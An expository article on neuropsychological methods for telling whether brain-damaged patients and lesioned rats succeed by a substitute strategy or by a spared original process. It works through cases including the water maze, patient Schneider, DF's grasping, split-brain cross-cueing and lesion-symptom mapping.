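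Once the patients had learned the pairs, the researchers put all 16 objects out together and asked the patients to sort the correct ones from the incorrect ones. Their performance fell sharply, although the task should be easy for anyone who remembers which objects were correct.

Sorting 16 objects might be harder than choosing between two, because a faint conscious memory could be enough to decide between a pair but too weak for judging each object alone. This explanation is less convincing because the patients showed no conscious memory of the objects and could not even say what the objects were. An unfamiliar request can also confuse or tire a patient. A tester can check for this by returning to the familiar version straight afterwards to see whether the score recovers.

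In earlier studies, HM and some other amnesic patients learned little or nothing when researchers tried to teach them pairs of objects. HM had become profoundly amnesic after surgeons removed parts of both his temporal lobes. The researchers concluded that people cannot learn this task by habit, although monkeys with comparable lesions had learned it. The later patients, who did learn the pairs, trained for many weeks, so a substitute may be available to a patient but not appear in a short study.

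### Rats that knew one route

Rats with damage to the hippocampus or its connections are a similar case, and the experimenter can film their routes. In the water maze, a rat swims in a round pool of cloudy water until it finds a platform just below the surface. As *Morris water maze* describes, the experimenter usually starts the rat from different points around the wall, and it soon swims more or less directly to the platform. The rat cannot see the platform, so the obvious way to find it from anywhere is to remember where it lies relative to things around the room. Many researchers think the hippocampus supports this kind of memory.

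Eichenbaum, Stewart and Morris (1990), in *Hippocampal representation in place learning*, trained rats with lesions of the fornix, a bundle of fibres connecting the hippocampus with deeper parts of the brain. They let each rat learn a particular route to the platform. The rats with lesions took slightly longer than healthy rats to reach their best times and occasionally narrowly missed the platform, but their escapes mostly looked normal. When the experimenters changed the starting position or the things around the room, only the healthy rats could still use what they had learned.

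Other tests indicated that both the healthy rats and the rats with lesions were using several distant landmarks, but that the rats with lesions could not use them flexibly. If that is right, the two groups used the same information in different ways. Eichenbaum and colleagues therefore did not think that the healthy rats had learned a place and the others a sequence of movements.

Hannesson (1995), in *Recovery of Spatial Performance in the Morris Water Maze Following Bilateral Transection*, doubted that these rats had learned the platform's location. They had always started from the same point, and on alternate trials the platform had been visible above the water. They could have learned to swim towards or away from a single landmark, which would get them to the platform as long as they started from that point.

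Hannesson reviews a 1989 experiment that gives a clearer sign of a substitute. Sutherland and Rodriguez found that rats with fornix lesions became much quicker at reaching the platform, and did no worse when it was moved to the opposite side of the pool. An animal that remembered the old place should have gone there first. These rats were apparently circling at a fixed distance from the wall, which would still lead them to the platform. Weak memory, tiredness or general slowness could explain why an animal does worse after a change, but can't easily explain why it does just as well. The result is much easier to interpret when a change should disrupt the original process but not the substitute.

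### When the original process is only weak

Hannesson tested whether rats with fornix lesions could recover a memory for places. The rats started from different points, never saw the platform during the main training, and had four trials a day for 13 days. At first they took indirect routes. With practice they swam straight to the platform, and when the experimenter lowered it out of reach, they searched in the right area. Circling the pool would not produce that kind of search, and a single memorised route would not work from every starting point.

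Hannesson then moved the platform. The rats with lesions again did much worse than healthy rats and again caught up after long practice. If their original ability had fully returned, they should have learned the second place as fast as healthy rats did. Hannesson concluded that they still had some capacity to learn places, but a slow and inefficient one. Training before surgery made the first deficit milder and the recovery quicker, but it did not help the rats learn the second place.

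The rats' poor performance after the platform moved probably reflected a weakened form of the original process, but on its own it could have been mistaken for proof that they had memorised a route. The same doubt applies when a rat fails from a new starting point. A weak memory for a place might be enough to guide the rat along a familiar path, where practice makes up for what the memory lacks, but not from somewhere new. To distinguish a weakened original process from a substitute, the experimenter has to let the animal keep practising the changed task. Steady improvement under conditions in which the substitute cannot work points to a surviving original process.

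Whishaw, Cassel and Jarrad (1995), in *Rats with fimbria-fornix lesions display a place response in a swimming pool*, raised another possibility, that such rats know where the platform is but have trouble learning how to get there. A new starting point requires a new path, so a rat with this problem would fail the transfer test even though it remembered where the platform was.

Conditions outside the test can also change the result. Wolff, Loukavenko and colleagues trained rats from a single starting point after damaging their anterior thalamus, which belongs to the same memory system as the hippocampus. Rats that lived in standard cages did poorly from new starting points, but rats with the same kind of lesion that lived in enriched surroundings after surgery coped with them. The enrichment may have helped the original process recover or given the rats a better substitute, and either could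 explain success from a new starting point.

Rats given the same lesion and training do not all adopt the same method. Webb, Paquette and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of allocentric spatial learning in male rats with large lesions*, re-examined the swimming paths of 53 rats that had lost, on average, 84 per cent of the hippocampus. Over the last four training trials, ten rats consistently circled towards the platform and eight consistently swam straight to it from different starting points. The other 35 had no consistent method. Lesion size did not predict which group a rat was in.

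Webb and colleagues take the eight direct swimmers as evidence that other brain regions can support memory for places. They note that these rats swam no further than healthy rats to reach the platform, but this is partly because they selected the group for short, direct paths. On a final trial without the platform, healthy rats spent more time than expected by chance in the quarter of the pool where it had been. The direct swimmers did not, which suggests that they remembered the place poorly. They had received only nine training trials, far fewer than Hannesson's rats, and Webb and colleagues think that more practice might have strengthened the memory.

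## Tests that block the suspected strategy

A blocking test keeps the task the same but stops the patient from using the suspected substitute strategy, to see whether performance falls. Suppose a man has multiplied by counting on his fingers ever since a stroke. Gripping a ball in each hand would stop him from counting that way, but it shouldn't affect people who remember the multiplication table. If his score falls and theirs do not, he probably depended on his fingers.

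Gripping two balls may also distract someone with a brain injury more than it distracts a healthy person. To check this, the tester can have the patient grip the balls during a task that is equally hard for him but does not involve his fingers, such as naming pictures of rare objects.

| Patient gripping the balls | Healthy people gripping the balls | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Worse at multiplying only | No change | He was counting on his fingers |
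| Worse at multiplying and naming | No change | The balls distract him |
| Worse at multiplying | Equally worse | The balls interfere with something everyone uses to multiply |
| No change | No change | He was not using his fingers, or he has switched to another substitute, such as counting silently |

### A soldier who read by tracing

Johann Schneider, a German soldier, was 24 when mine splinters wounded the back of his head in June 1915. The following year, Kurt Goldstein and the psychologist Adhémar Gelb examined him at a hospital for brain injuries in Frankfurt. *Patient Schn* (Marotta and Behrmann, 2004) reviews Gelb and Goldstein's 1918 report, which describes a man with sharp eyesight who could not see shapes. Gelb and Goldstein believed that he saw patches of colour and knew their rough size and position, but could not combine edges and lines into a whole.

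Schneider could still read. He traced each letter with a finger, writing the letters one on top of another, and moved his head along the same lines. Gelb and Goldstein thought he recognised the letters from the feel of these movements. Long words could take him 10 seconds, but the method worked so well that he did not complain of poor vision. His difficulty became obvious only in special tests.

The examiners blocked the method in two ways. When they prevented Schneider from moving his head or body, he could not read words at all. His reading also broke down when they showed him words very briefly. The brief displays are weaker evidence, because any slow reader would struggle with them, just as with a time limit. Keeping him still was a more specific test, since healthy people can read without moving their heads or hands.

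Later researchers doubted much of this. In 1949, Bay, Lauenstein and Cibis reported that the remaining splinters lay outside the skull and that there was no sign of a penetrating wound. Schneider probably did have brain damage, because earlier examinations had found signs of raised pressure in the skull. But Bay also watched him read and found that his head movements did not match the letters, syllables or words in number or direction. Schneider could not have identified letters from movements that did not vary with them, so stopping the movements should not have affected his reading.

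Another critic, Jung, noted that Schneider recognised most objects and seemed to start tracing only when psychologists tested him. Goldenberg argued in 2003 that Gelb and Goldstein had been too eager to find a case that illustrated their theory of the mind, and that Schneider had learned to behave like one. Schneider could describe what was happening in a painting, which is hard to explain if he saw only patches of colour.

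A patient who has learned what the examiner expects may fail when the examiner blocks the strategy, whether or not he needs the strategy. Bay's comparison of movements with letters helps check for this. A tester could also guide the patient's finger through the wrong letter. Someone who really reads by the feel of the movement should then name the letter the finger traced, not the one on the page. However, Bay and Jung examined Schneider some three decades after Gelb and Goldstein did, and his way of reading may have changed in that time.

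Marotta and Behrmann doubt that the tracing was only for show, because other patients with similar problems have started tracing spontaneously. They suggest that Schneider had what neuropsychologists now call integrative agnosia, in which a person can see the parts of an object but has trouble combining them. This diagnosis would make the tracing more plausible, since a person has to see a line reasonably well to follow it.

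In 1982 Landis and colleagues described a patient, X, whose difficulties were very similar to Schneider's and who also made writing movements to help himself recognise what he saw. They concluded that X was genuinely compensating for brain damage and that Schneider probably had been too. However, X made the same movements when he had to name something from a spoken definition, with nothing to look at, so they may have helped him find words rather than analyse shapes. Holding X's hand still would have impaired his reading in either case, so a blocking test would have shown that he needed the movements but not why.

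A tester can learn more by comparing performance with and without the strategy on a narrower task. *Visually- and motor-based knowledge of letters* (2002) describes VSB, a man with pure alexia who said that he could no longer picture letters or words. He did very badly on tests that required him to imagine the shapes of letters, but improved dramatically when he could trace each letter with his finger. Tracing probably gave him access to knowledge of these shapes that he could not reach through visual imagery.

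### Does DF grasp by sight or by touch?

In 1988 carbon monoxide nearly killed a 34-year-old woman known as DF. Afterwards she could see colours and textures but could not tell a triangle from a circle. Goodale, Milner and colleagues (1991) found in *A neurological dissociation between perceiving objects and grasping them* that she could still guide her hand accurately towards objects whose size and orientation she could not report. When she reached for a block, she opened her finger and thumb wider for a wide block than for a narrow one. Her answers were unrelated to the block's real width when she had to show it without reaching.

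Goodale and Milner proposed in 1992 that two pathways leave the brain's early visual areas. In their account, the ventral stream, which runs to the lower temporal lobe, supports perception, and the dorsal stream, which runs to the back of the parietal lobe, guides action. DF's worst damage was in the ventral stream, so they regarded her grasping as a spared function of the dorsal stream. But if she used a substitute method to grasp, her success would be much weaker evidence that the dorsal stream computes object size.

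DF seems to use substitutes for some tasks. Dijkerman and Milner argued in 1997 that she could copy by imagining the movements involved, which would be a mental version of Schneider's tracing. Holding her hand still would not block an imagined movement, so a tester would have to occupy her with some other movement. But that movement could itself help her, because Schenk and Milner (2006), in *Concurrent visuomotor behaviour improves form discrimination in a patient with visual form agnosia*, found that DF became better at telling shapes apart while she carried out a visually guided movement.

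Thomas Schenk later suggested that DF's grasping depended on a substitute too. Someone who picks up a block feels its size, but someone who only estimates its width does not. In *No dissociation between perception and action in patient DF when haptic feedback is withdrawn* (2012), Schenk used a mirror to separate what DF saw from what she touched. She looked at the reflection of a cylinder and reached behind the mirror to where it appeared to be. Her grip varied normally with the size of the cylinder she saw if a matching one stood there, but did not vary with size if nothing was there.

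The hand opens to its widest before it reaches the object, so touch comes too late to help with the grasp in progress. Schenk proposed that DF used touch to improve her next grasp. On his account, feeling where her finger and thumb ended up helped her correct a poor visual estimate, and without this correction her vision was not good enough to guide her hand.

Whitwell, Milner and colleagues (2014), in *DF's Visual Brain in Action*, gave DF an object to grasp on every trial but prevented touch from telling her the size of the cylinder she saw. She saw the reflection of a cylinder 3.5, 4.8 or 6 centimetres wide, but the one she grasped behind the mirror was always 4.8 centimetres wide. The researchers also ordered the cylinders so that anyone relying on the size felt on the previous trial would show no relationship between grip and visible size.

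The table shows how many millimetres, on average, the gap between finger and thumb grew for each extra millimetre of visible width. It also includes tests with Efron blocks, which are rectangular blocks that differ in width but have the same surface area.

| Task | DF | 24 healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Grasping cylinders in direct view | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Grasping behind the mirror, with a matching cylinder | 0.33 | 0.55 |
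| Grasping behind the mirror, always the same cylinder | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Showing the width of cylinders without grasping | 0.65 | 1.03 |
| Grasping Efron blocks | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Showing the width of Efron blocks without grasping | 0.06 | 0.95 |

With the unchanging cylinder, DF's grip still opened about 5.5 millimetres wider for the largest reflection than for the smallest, compared with about 10 millimetres for the healthy people. Everyone's grip varied less than it had with a matching cylinder, because people gradually adjusted to the size they kept feeling, but the reduction was no greater for DF than for the others. If she had needed touch to judge each cylinder's width, the difference in her grip should have dropped to about zero.

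If Schenk is right that feeling an object makes up for DF's poor sight, she should judge widths better when she can pick up each block after giving her estimate. The researchers also tested this in 30 trials with Efron blocks, and her estimates still had no reliable relationship to the real widths.

These results count strongly against the idea that DF gets the size of each object from touch, but are less decisive against the idea that touch keeps a weak visual estimate properly adjusted. DF did the trials with the unchanging cylinder straight after 38 grasps, the first 10 of them practice, in which touch had matched what she saw, so an earlier adjustment might not have worn off.

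Overall size was another cue, since wider cylinders were larger and DF's estimates of them show that she could judge overall size. Efron blocks remove this cue, and DF's grip still varied with their width while her estimates did not. But in those trials she grasped the block she was looking at, so touch was informative again. The experiment did not combine Efron blocks with uninformative touch, which would have blocked both substitutes at once.

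### Closing the hand on nothing

DF failed in Schenk's experiment when there was no cylinder behind the mirror. Whitwell and colleagues argue that without an object to touch, anyone's grasp becomes a pantomime, in which the person acts out a movement based on what the object looks like. Healthy people can do this because they see the shape, but DF can't see it, so she fails even though the process that guides her ordinary grasping is intact.

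The results from healthy people in Schenk's experiment support this explanation. When there was nothing to touch, their grips varied more steeply with the size of the reflection, much as they do when people show an object's width without reaching for it. *Real-time vision, tactile cues, and visual form agnosia* also reports that removing touch from an otherwise natural grasping task makes people's grasps look like pantomimes. If so, Schenk's block removed a possible substitute but also stopped healthy people from grasping in the usual way.

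Schenk also mixed trials that had a cylinder behind the mirror with trials that had none, and reported that this changed DF's grip more than the average healthy person's. Whitwell and Buckingham (2013), in *Reframing the action and perception dissociation in DF*, noticed that the healthy people's grips had become less responsive to size when the trials were mixed. The difference between DF and the healthy people may therefore have come mostly from the change in the healthy people's grips.

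The pantomime account also has a weakness. DF could judge the widths of cylinders fairly well in the later experiment, and better than chance in one of Schenk's perceptual tests. If she was pantomiming based on what she perceived, her grip should have varied at least a little with the size of the reflection. Perhaps she did not think to use the overall size of the cylinders, or could not use it quickly enough.

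A delay blocks a different process, the use of live vision to guide the hand. In a 1994 experiment, DF saw an object and then had to wait two seconds before showing how she would have picked it up. Her grip no longer varied with the object's size, although healthy people can still match their grip to size after 30 seconds. This suggests that DF's ordinary grasping depends on live vision. Poor memory is an unlikely explanation, because she opened her hand wider for an imaginary orange than for an imaginary strawberry.

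A later review, *The Two Visual Systems Hypothesis* (Whitwell, Milner and Goodale, 2014), combined several studies in which DF grasped Efron blocks under natural conditions. Her grip varied with block width less than healthy people's did, a modest but significant difference. Her dorsal stream is also damaged, though a part of it associated with grasping is still active when she picks things up. Her grasping looks like a somewhat weakened version of the ordinary process. Her case is therefore good evidence that people can grasp without normal perception of shape, but her widespread damage makes it harder to say which tissue is responsible.

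### Naming what the other hemisphere saw

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that connects the brain's two hemispheres. In these "split-brain" patients, an image flashed to the left of where they are looking reaches mainly the right hemisphere, while speech usually depends on the left. In early experiments, patients often said they had seen nothing on the left, yet could pick out the matching object with the left hand.

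Some patients could nevertheless name things that appeared on the left. In 1971 Michael Gazzaniga and Steven Hillyard flashed numbers to two of them, LB and CC. Both could say which of two numbers had appeared, but took 200 to 300 ms longer when it was on the left than on the right. LB could also name any number from 2 to 9 on the left, but the larger the number, the longer he took.

LB said he counted silently until a number "stood out". Apparently his left hemisphere did the counting, and his right hemisphere, which had seen the number, reacted when the count reached it. Researchers call this cross-cueing, in which one hemisphere passes information to the other through an indirect signal. According to *Unifying control over the body* (Volz, Hillyard and colleagues, including Gazzaniga, 2018), the experiment did not show whether the signal was a tiny muscle movement or travelled through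 deeper parts of the brain.

A researcher who recorded only LB's answers might have concluded that his right hemisphere could speak, or that the corpus callosum was not needed for naming things seen on the left. An experimenter could block the counting strategy by never repeating a picture, because LB would then have no list to count through. Choosing between two possible answers takes one yes-or-no signal, and choosing among eight takes three, but no short series of signals could identify an arbitrary picture.

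Another patient used a more visible cue. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) describes how MacKay and MacKay flashed a digit to the left and trained the patient to guess it aloud while his left hand pointed up or down to indicate a higher or lower number. This looks like one hemisphere guiding the other's guesses, but de Haan and colleagues point out that the patient may have known the digit all along and had trouble saying it, so that guessing only helped him find the word. Holding his left hand still could help decide between these explanations, because if he already knew the digit, he should still recognise the right answer when he said it.

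Johnson (1980) found that LB could name two items flashed at the same time, one on each side, but could not say whether they were the same before naming them. Another patient, NG, could compare such items but could not name the one on the left. Johnson thought that LB probably used speech from the right hemisphere to name items on the left. Silent counting might also explain LB's results if he had to compare the items before he finished counting, so response times would be more informative than the answers alone.

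### One mind or a practised workaround?

Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017), in *Split brain*, challenged the usual description of split-brain patients. They tested two people whose scans confirmed that the corpus callosum was completely cut. Neither could compare an item on the left with one on the right, but both could report the presence of things anywhere in view. They could also recognise the things' location, orientation and identity well above chance, whether they answered with either hand or in words. The researchers concluded that the operation had divided perception but not consciousness.

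Volz and colleagues think that the patients may have been cross-cueing. A slight movement of the eyes or face could reveal where an item was, but hardly what it was. They argue that Pinto's results fit this prediction because patients could report the location but not the identity of an item that the responding hemisphere had not seen. This is hard to reconcile with Pinto's own summary, in which patients also recognized identity well above chance with every kind of response.

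Pinto and colleagues replied that cross-cueing should take time, yet the patients responded about as fast with one hand as with the other. Volz and colleagues answered that people who have lived without a corpus callosum for many years, and have had to avoid obstacles on both sides, may have become very fast at cross-cueing. This is possible, but it makes cross-cueing harder to test, because both slow and fast responses would then be consistent with it. Volz and colleagues also noted that Pinto's group had not reported response times for the spoken answers, where a delay would have been most informative.

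The patients may not have needed cues. Each hemisphere has some control over the arm on its own side, so in simple tasks the hemisphere that saw the item could have directed either hand. Same-side arm control could not explain the spoken answers, but information about location may also pass through deep brain connections that the surgeons left intact.

When one hemisphere can control both hands, the two hemispheres can appear to share knowledge. Researchers flashed "bow" to one hemisphere of a patient called JW and "arrow" to the other, and his left hand drew a bow and arrow, as if he had combined the two words. But drawing each word separately would give the same picture, so the researchers then used "hot" and "dog", which make a different picture when their meanings are combined. JW's left hand drew a fire and then a dog on top of it, but he never drew a hot dog.

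To rule out cross-cueing, Volz and colleagues recommend recording eye movements and muscle activity throughout an experiment. The recordings could reveal a hidden cue, which the experimenter could then try to block, but they would not detect a signal that travelled entirely within the brain.

### Patients with recent operations

If cross-cueing takes years to perfect, patients tested soon after surgery should show less of it. According to Discover magazine, Pinto's patients had their operations decades ago, and his group accepted that these patients might have developed new ways to combine information. Researchers have since begun to study a group of German patients who, according to a Cognitive Neuroscience Society symposium programme, had surgery in the last few years.

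*No Disconnection Syndrome after Near-Complete Callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) compared three patients whose corpus callosum was completely cut with one who kept only part of the splenium, the rear end of the corpus callosum. The tests covered vision, touch, spatial ability and language. The three with complete cuts did well when one hemisphere could do the task alone but poorly when the two had to share information. The fourth had no such difficulty on any of the tests.

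The failures of the first three patients fit the idea that cross-cueing takes time to learn, but the patients and the tests differed from Pinto's in other ways. Retesting the same patients after several years would be more convincing, especially if researchers recorded muscle activity each time. Even then, better performance could come from stronger connections deep in the brain instead of better cues.

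Normal performance after severe brain damage may not depend on a new strategy. The fourth patient performed normally after losing nearly all of the corpus callosum, apparently because the small part that survived was enough. A related brain-scanning study, *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* (2025), found that activity in the two hemispheres remained widely coordinated in patients who kept some of these fibres. Surviving fibres cannot explain Pinto's results, because scans of Pinto's patients showed a complete cut.

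Coordinated activity doesn't prove that areas are connected either. In patients with complete cuts, some areas for movement and sensation still seemed to work together across the hemispheres, although the patients' behaviour showed that the hemispheres were disconnected. A poster for the Cognitive Neuroscience Society describes a follow-up that had eight patients watch a film to test whether receiving the same sights and sounds could make separate hemispheres appear connected.

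### When a block goes wrong

Blocking a suspected strategy can also disturb the original process. The mirror apparatus did this even when a matching cylinder stood behind the mirror. People could not see their own hands, and when they lifted the cylinder, its reflection stayed where it was. Many healthy participants found this strange, and both their grips and DF's varied less with object size than in direct view. Comparing a patient with healthy people only partly guards against this problem, because the same disturbance may do more harm to a process that brain damage has already weakened.

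A tester can vary the block to help work out why it does or doesn't impair performance. With Schneider, for example, an examiner might have restrained only his hand, only his head, or a leg that he did not use for tracing. If restraining the leg had also impaired his reading, the restraint itself would have been the likely cause. Restraining only his hand might have had no effect because he could have kept tracing with his head.

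Blocking one substitute strategy may also force a patient to find another, especially during a long test. The first few trials after the block begins can therefore be more informative than the average across the whole test. A sudden fall in performance followed by a gradual recovery suggests that the patient depended on the blocked strategy and then replaced it. Healthy people may show a smaller version of this pattern as they get used to an awkward restraint.

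Testers can deliberately block only the strategies they suspect. LB's counting showed in his response times, and he could describe it, but another patient might use a cue without knowing it. Removing a whole class of information helps because the tester does not need to guess exactly how the patient would have used it. Efron blocks do this by equalising surface area. However, passing such a test shows only that the patient did not need the blocked information, and the patient may still be using some other substitute.

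## How a change of strategy distorts lesion maps

Blocking and transfer tests take time, so researchers usually give them to only a few patients. Studies that try to locate a function, however, often pool a hundred patients or more and give everyone the same short tests. The standard way to analyse such data is lesion-symptom mapping, in which researchers look for brain areas where damage is associated with low scores. If some patients use a new strategy to reach a normal score, the map can be wrong even when every scan and score is accurate.

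### How researchers make a lesion map

Researchers trace each patient's lesion on a scan and fit the scan to a standard brain so they can compare the same place in everyone. They divide the standard brain into small cubes called voxels and, at each voxel, compare the scores of patients with damage there to the scores of patients without it, as *Brain substrates of visual scene memory* (2025) describes. With thousands of voxels, some differences will appear by chance, so researchers set a strict statistical threshold. Many also leave out voxels where very few patients have damage.

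According to *Lesion mapping in neuropsychological research* (Moore, Demeyere and colleagues, 2023), the main reason for using lesion mapping is that, unlike a scan of brain activity, it can show which regions are necessary for a task. But if patients can reach the same score in another way, the map will not show which regions the original way required.

### An example with two regions

Suppose region A runs a fast method for some task and region B runs a slow one. Healthy people use the fast method. People who have lost A use the slow one, and people who have lost both regions mostly fail. A study tests four groups of equal size, with these invented results:

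| Damage | Correct answers | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 1 s |
| A only | 95% | 5 s |
| B only | 98% | 1 s |
| A and B | 10% | 5 s |

The two groups with damage to A average 52.5 per cent and the two groups without it average 98 per cent, so damage to A seems to lower the score by 45.5 points. For B, the averages are 54 and 96.5 per cent, a difference of 42.5 points. On the map, A and B look almost equally responsible for the task, although healthy people use A to do it.

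The map would look much the same if the task required both regions at once. Patients who had lost either region would then score 10 per cent, and damage to each would seem to lower scores by 44 points. Comparing one region at a time hardly distinguishes a task that requires both regions from a task that requires only one.

Suppose the study has no patients with damage to both regions. This could happen because A and B get their blood from different arteries, so few strokes damage both, or because people with very large strokes are too ill to test. Damage to A then lowers scores by only 3 points, which researchers could easily miss in a study of ordinary size, and patients with damage to B score 1.5 points higher than the rest. The researchers would probably conclude, wrongly, that the task does not require A.

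Even a few of these patients change the result. In a study of 100 people, 50 have no damage to either region, 24 have lost only A, 24 have lost only B and two have lost both. Damage to A then lowers the score by 9.5 points and damage to B lowers it by 5.8. The brain works the same way in all three versions of the study, and only the mix of patients differs.

Response times point to A in every version of the study. With four equal groups, damage to A adds 4 seconds and damage to B adds nothing. Without the doubly damaged group, damage to A still adds 4 seconds, while patients with damage to B are 2 seconds faster than the others on average. The times of doubly damaged patients are hard to measure because they give so few correct answers, but this matters little here because, with equal groups, a longer time for these patients would increase the apparent effects of damage to A and to B by the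 same amount, and the effect of damage to A would still be 4 seconds larger.

Real response times are harder to interpret, because a patient may also be slow to speak or press a button. A map of response times would then include regions that control the mouth or the hand. Researchers can reduce this problem by subtracting each patient's time on an easy task that needs the same kind of response.

### Early and late maps

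The map may also depend on when researchers test the patients. Suppose people who have lost only A need months to become good at the slow method and get 20 per cent right in the first week. With four equal groups, an early map would show that damage to A lowers scores by 83 points and damage to B by 5. A year later, the same patients would produce the misleading map, with drops of 45.5 and 42.5 points.

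Ochfeld, Newhart and colleagues (2010), in *Ischemia in Broca Area Is Associated With Broca Aphasia*, found a large change of this kind. Broca's area is a part of the left frontal lobe that Paul Broca linked to speech in the 1860s. Damage to it is supposed to cause Broca's aphasia, in which speech is slow and effortful. The researchers checked right-handed patients with left-hemisphere strokes for this condition or global aphasia, a severe loss of both speech and understanding. Within 48 hours of the stroke, patients with damage to any part of Broca's area were much more likely to have one of these conditions. More than six months after a stroke, the researchers found no reliable association.

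Most of the early and late patients were different people, but the researchers followed 20 patients from one stage to the other. They measured the association between damage and aphasia with chi-squared, which is zero when two things are unrelated. For damage to any part of Broca's area, chi-squared fell from 20 to 0. The highest possible value with 20 patients is 20, so at first the patients with this damage must have been exactly those with the aphasia. For damage to the whole area, chi-squared fell from 16.4 to 3.2, equivalent to a correlation falling from about 0.9 to 0.4. The later value is not statistically significant, but with so few patients, a moderate association is still possible.

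A change of strategy could explain this result, but so could better blood flow. A blocked artery can leave tissue alive but without enough blood to work. If the tissue around Broca's area was in this state at first, its failure to work could have caused much of the early aphasia, and the tissue could then have recovered. Ochfeld and colleagues themselves concluded that early aphasia can indicate which artery's territory is short of blood, even if a scan shows little or no dead tissue.

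*Comparing the brain–behaviour relationship in acute and chronic stroke aphasia* (Busby, Hillis and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which Karnath and Rennig tested lesion mapping on a function whose location was already known. Arm weakness after a stroke comes mainly from damage to the corticospinal tract, which runs from the motor cortex to the spinal cord. In 60 patients, maps based on early scans and early tests of arm movement correctly identified this tract. Maps based on later tests did so only when the researchers left out patients who had recovered.

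Leaving out recovered patients also helps in the invented example. If the late study excludes everyone who lost only A and then recovered, damage to A lowers scores by 88 points and damage to B lowers them by 44. But researchers need early test results to do this. Without them, a patient who lost A and now scores 95 per cent looks much like one who lost B and never had a problem.

Busby and colleagues found much less difference between early and late maps. They compared 63 people within ten days of a stroke with 109 who had had aphasia for at least a year or so. Every region linked to overall aphasia severity in the early group was also linked to it in the late group, and 19 more regions were linked to it only in the late group. Statistical models trained on one group predicted severity in the other about as well as models trained on that other group.

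These results are weaker evidence for localization than they appear. The late group included only people who still had aphasia, which excluded anyone who had fully compensated. Total lesion size also predicted severity almost as well as the damage to each region did, so a model can predict severity in both groups without showing that the same regions matter in both. Busby and colleagues acknowledge that the similarity may hold only for broad measures such as overall severity.

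Lesion maps made early and late after a stroke may differ more for specific abilities. *From acute neglect to chronic constructional deficits* (2025) divided patients' problems with attention and with copying or assembling shapes into three components, and found distinct patterns of damage at the two stages.

### Speech after damage to Broca's area

Lesion maps made long after a stroke often show no link between Broca's area and speech. In *Is Broca's area critical for speech and language?*, Herron, Schendel and colleagues (2024) studied 173 people with long-standing strokes in the left hemisphere. Damage to Broca's area was not associated with poor performance on any of the speech and language tests. Enough patients had damage there for the study to detect an effect, but those patients ranged from having no aphasia to global aphasia. Herron and colleagues suggest that surrounding regions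 can compensate for the loss.

Patients with damage to Broca's area may have had little to compensate for. *Damage to Broca's area does not contribute to long-term speech production outcome* (Gajardo-Vidal et al., 2021) examined 134 stroke patients and attributed lasting speech problems to damage in nearby white matter, the fibres that connect brain regions. A stroke that destroys Broca's area often cuts these fibres too, so earlier studies could have attributed the effects of fibre damage to Broca's area.

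But other evidence suggests that healthy people do use Broca's area to speak. *Wernicke's functional neuroanatomy model of language turns 150* (2024) reviews a study of 598 people in which electrical stimulation of the area stopped speech or made people unable to name things. The review also notes that surgeons can remove the area without causing Broca's aphasia. Both findings can be true if patients can find another way to speak after losing the area. The findings do not show whether other tissue takes over the same steps or patients start to use different ones.

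In *Brain regions that support accurate speech production after damage to Broca's area*, Lorca-Puls, Gajardo-Vidal and colleagues (2021) scanned seven patients to see how they manage with damage to the rear part of Broca's area. Their strokes had happened years earlier. The patients read and repeated made-up words such as "dees" and "fint", which require putting together an unfamiliar series of sounds. The table compares their average scores with those of healthy people and of patients whose strokes had spared this part of the brain.

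| | 55 healthy people | 7 patients with damage to the area | 28 patients with damage elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: correct | 98.1% | 82.1% | 87.7% |
| Reading: time | 0.85 s | 1.22 s | 1.07 s |
| Repeating: correct | 97.7% | 83.9% | 84.6% |
| Repeating: time | 1.25 s | 1.40 s | 1.36 s |

Most of the seven patients scored within or close to the normal range, but as a group they were slower than healthy people, like the patients who had lost region A in the invented example. But patients with damage elsewhere were also slow, and the difference between the two patient groups was not statistically reliable on either task. The healthy people were about 20 years younger on average, which could account for some of the difference in speed. These response times therefore do not link slowness specifically to damage in Broca's area, as they linked it to the loss of region A in the example.

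When the seven patients answered correctly, part of the cerebellum on the right was more active than in either comparison group. The cerebellum is a structure at the back of the brain, best known for its role in movement. The region on the right that matches the damaged one was also more active than in healthy people. Healthy people used both regions in all 13 of the study's tasks, including two done silently. Lorca-Puls and colleagues think both regions help control many kinds of mental work. The patients may have been doing the task in the usual way with more effort, or using a new strategy that relied more on these regions.

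Half of the made-up words had one syllable and half had two, which could help show whether patients were planning a word one piece at a time. If they were, a second syllable should slow them much more than it slows healthy people. But a weakened version of the ordinary process could also cause some extra slowing, as it could in letter-by-letter reading.

The study also provides little evidence about how often people compensate, because it included only patients who got more than half of the answers right on at least one of the two tasks. Even among these patients, none felt their speech had fully returned to normal a year after the stroke.

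### Other reasons why patients recover

A late map can also miss a region because of restitution or takeover. Restitution can occur when blood flow improves or when distant regions that became less active after the stroke recover. Therapy may also strengthen what remains of the old process. Early and late maps may also differ because researchers recruited different kinds of patients for each.

Tests of speed, errors and transfer can help distinguish restitution from a new strategy in patients who now score normally. Takeover, in which other tissue carries out the old steps, is harder to identify because that tissue may perform them well or badly.

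Damage outside region A gives another clue to whether recovery depends on region B. If it does, patients who have lost A should recover well only if B is intact. As with a second stroke, this pattern would show that B supports the recovered ability but not which process B runs.

### Maps of combinations

Since the problem comes from looking at one region at a time, researchers have developed methods that consider many regions together. *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches* (Zavaglia, Malherbe and colleagues, 2024) tested such methods on problems with known answers. The researchers took real lesion scans from 581 stroke patients and divided the brain into 41 regions. They invented functions, chose one or two regions to support each, and calculated how every patient would score. In one set of tests, a patient failed only if both chosen regions had substantial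 damage, almost as in the invented example above.

Standard lesion-symptom mapping found both of the chosen regions every time, but it also implicated 55 per cent of the regions that had no role. A stroke tends to damage neighbouring regions together, so an unimportant region next to an important one can appear to have a role. The standard method classified 47 per cent of regions correctly, while two methods that consider many regions at once classified 93 and 98 per cent correctly.

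The newer methods did worse when the score fell gradually with the amount of damage to the two regions, classifying only 64 and 52 per cent of regions correctly, compared with 33 per cent for the standard method. Zavaglia and colleagues also cite a comparison by Ivanova and colleagues that found no clear advantage for methods of this kind. *Methodological Choices Strongly Modulate the Sensitivity and Specificity of Lesion‐Symptom Mapping Analyses* (2026) found that accuracy depends heavily on how researchers do the analysis.

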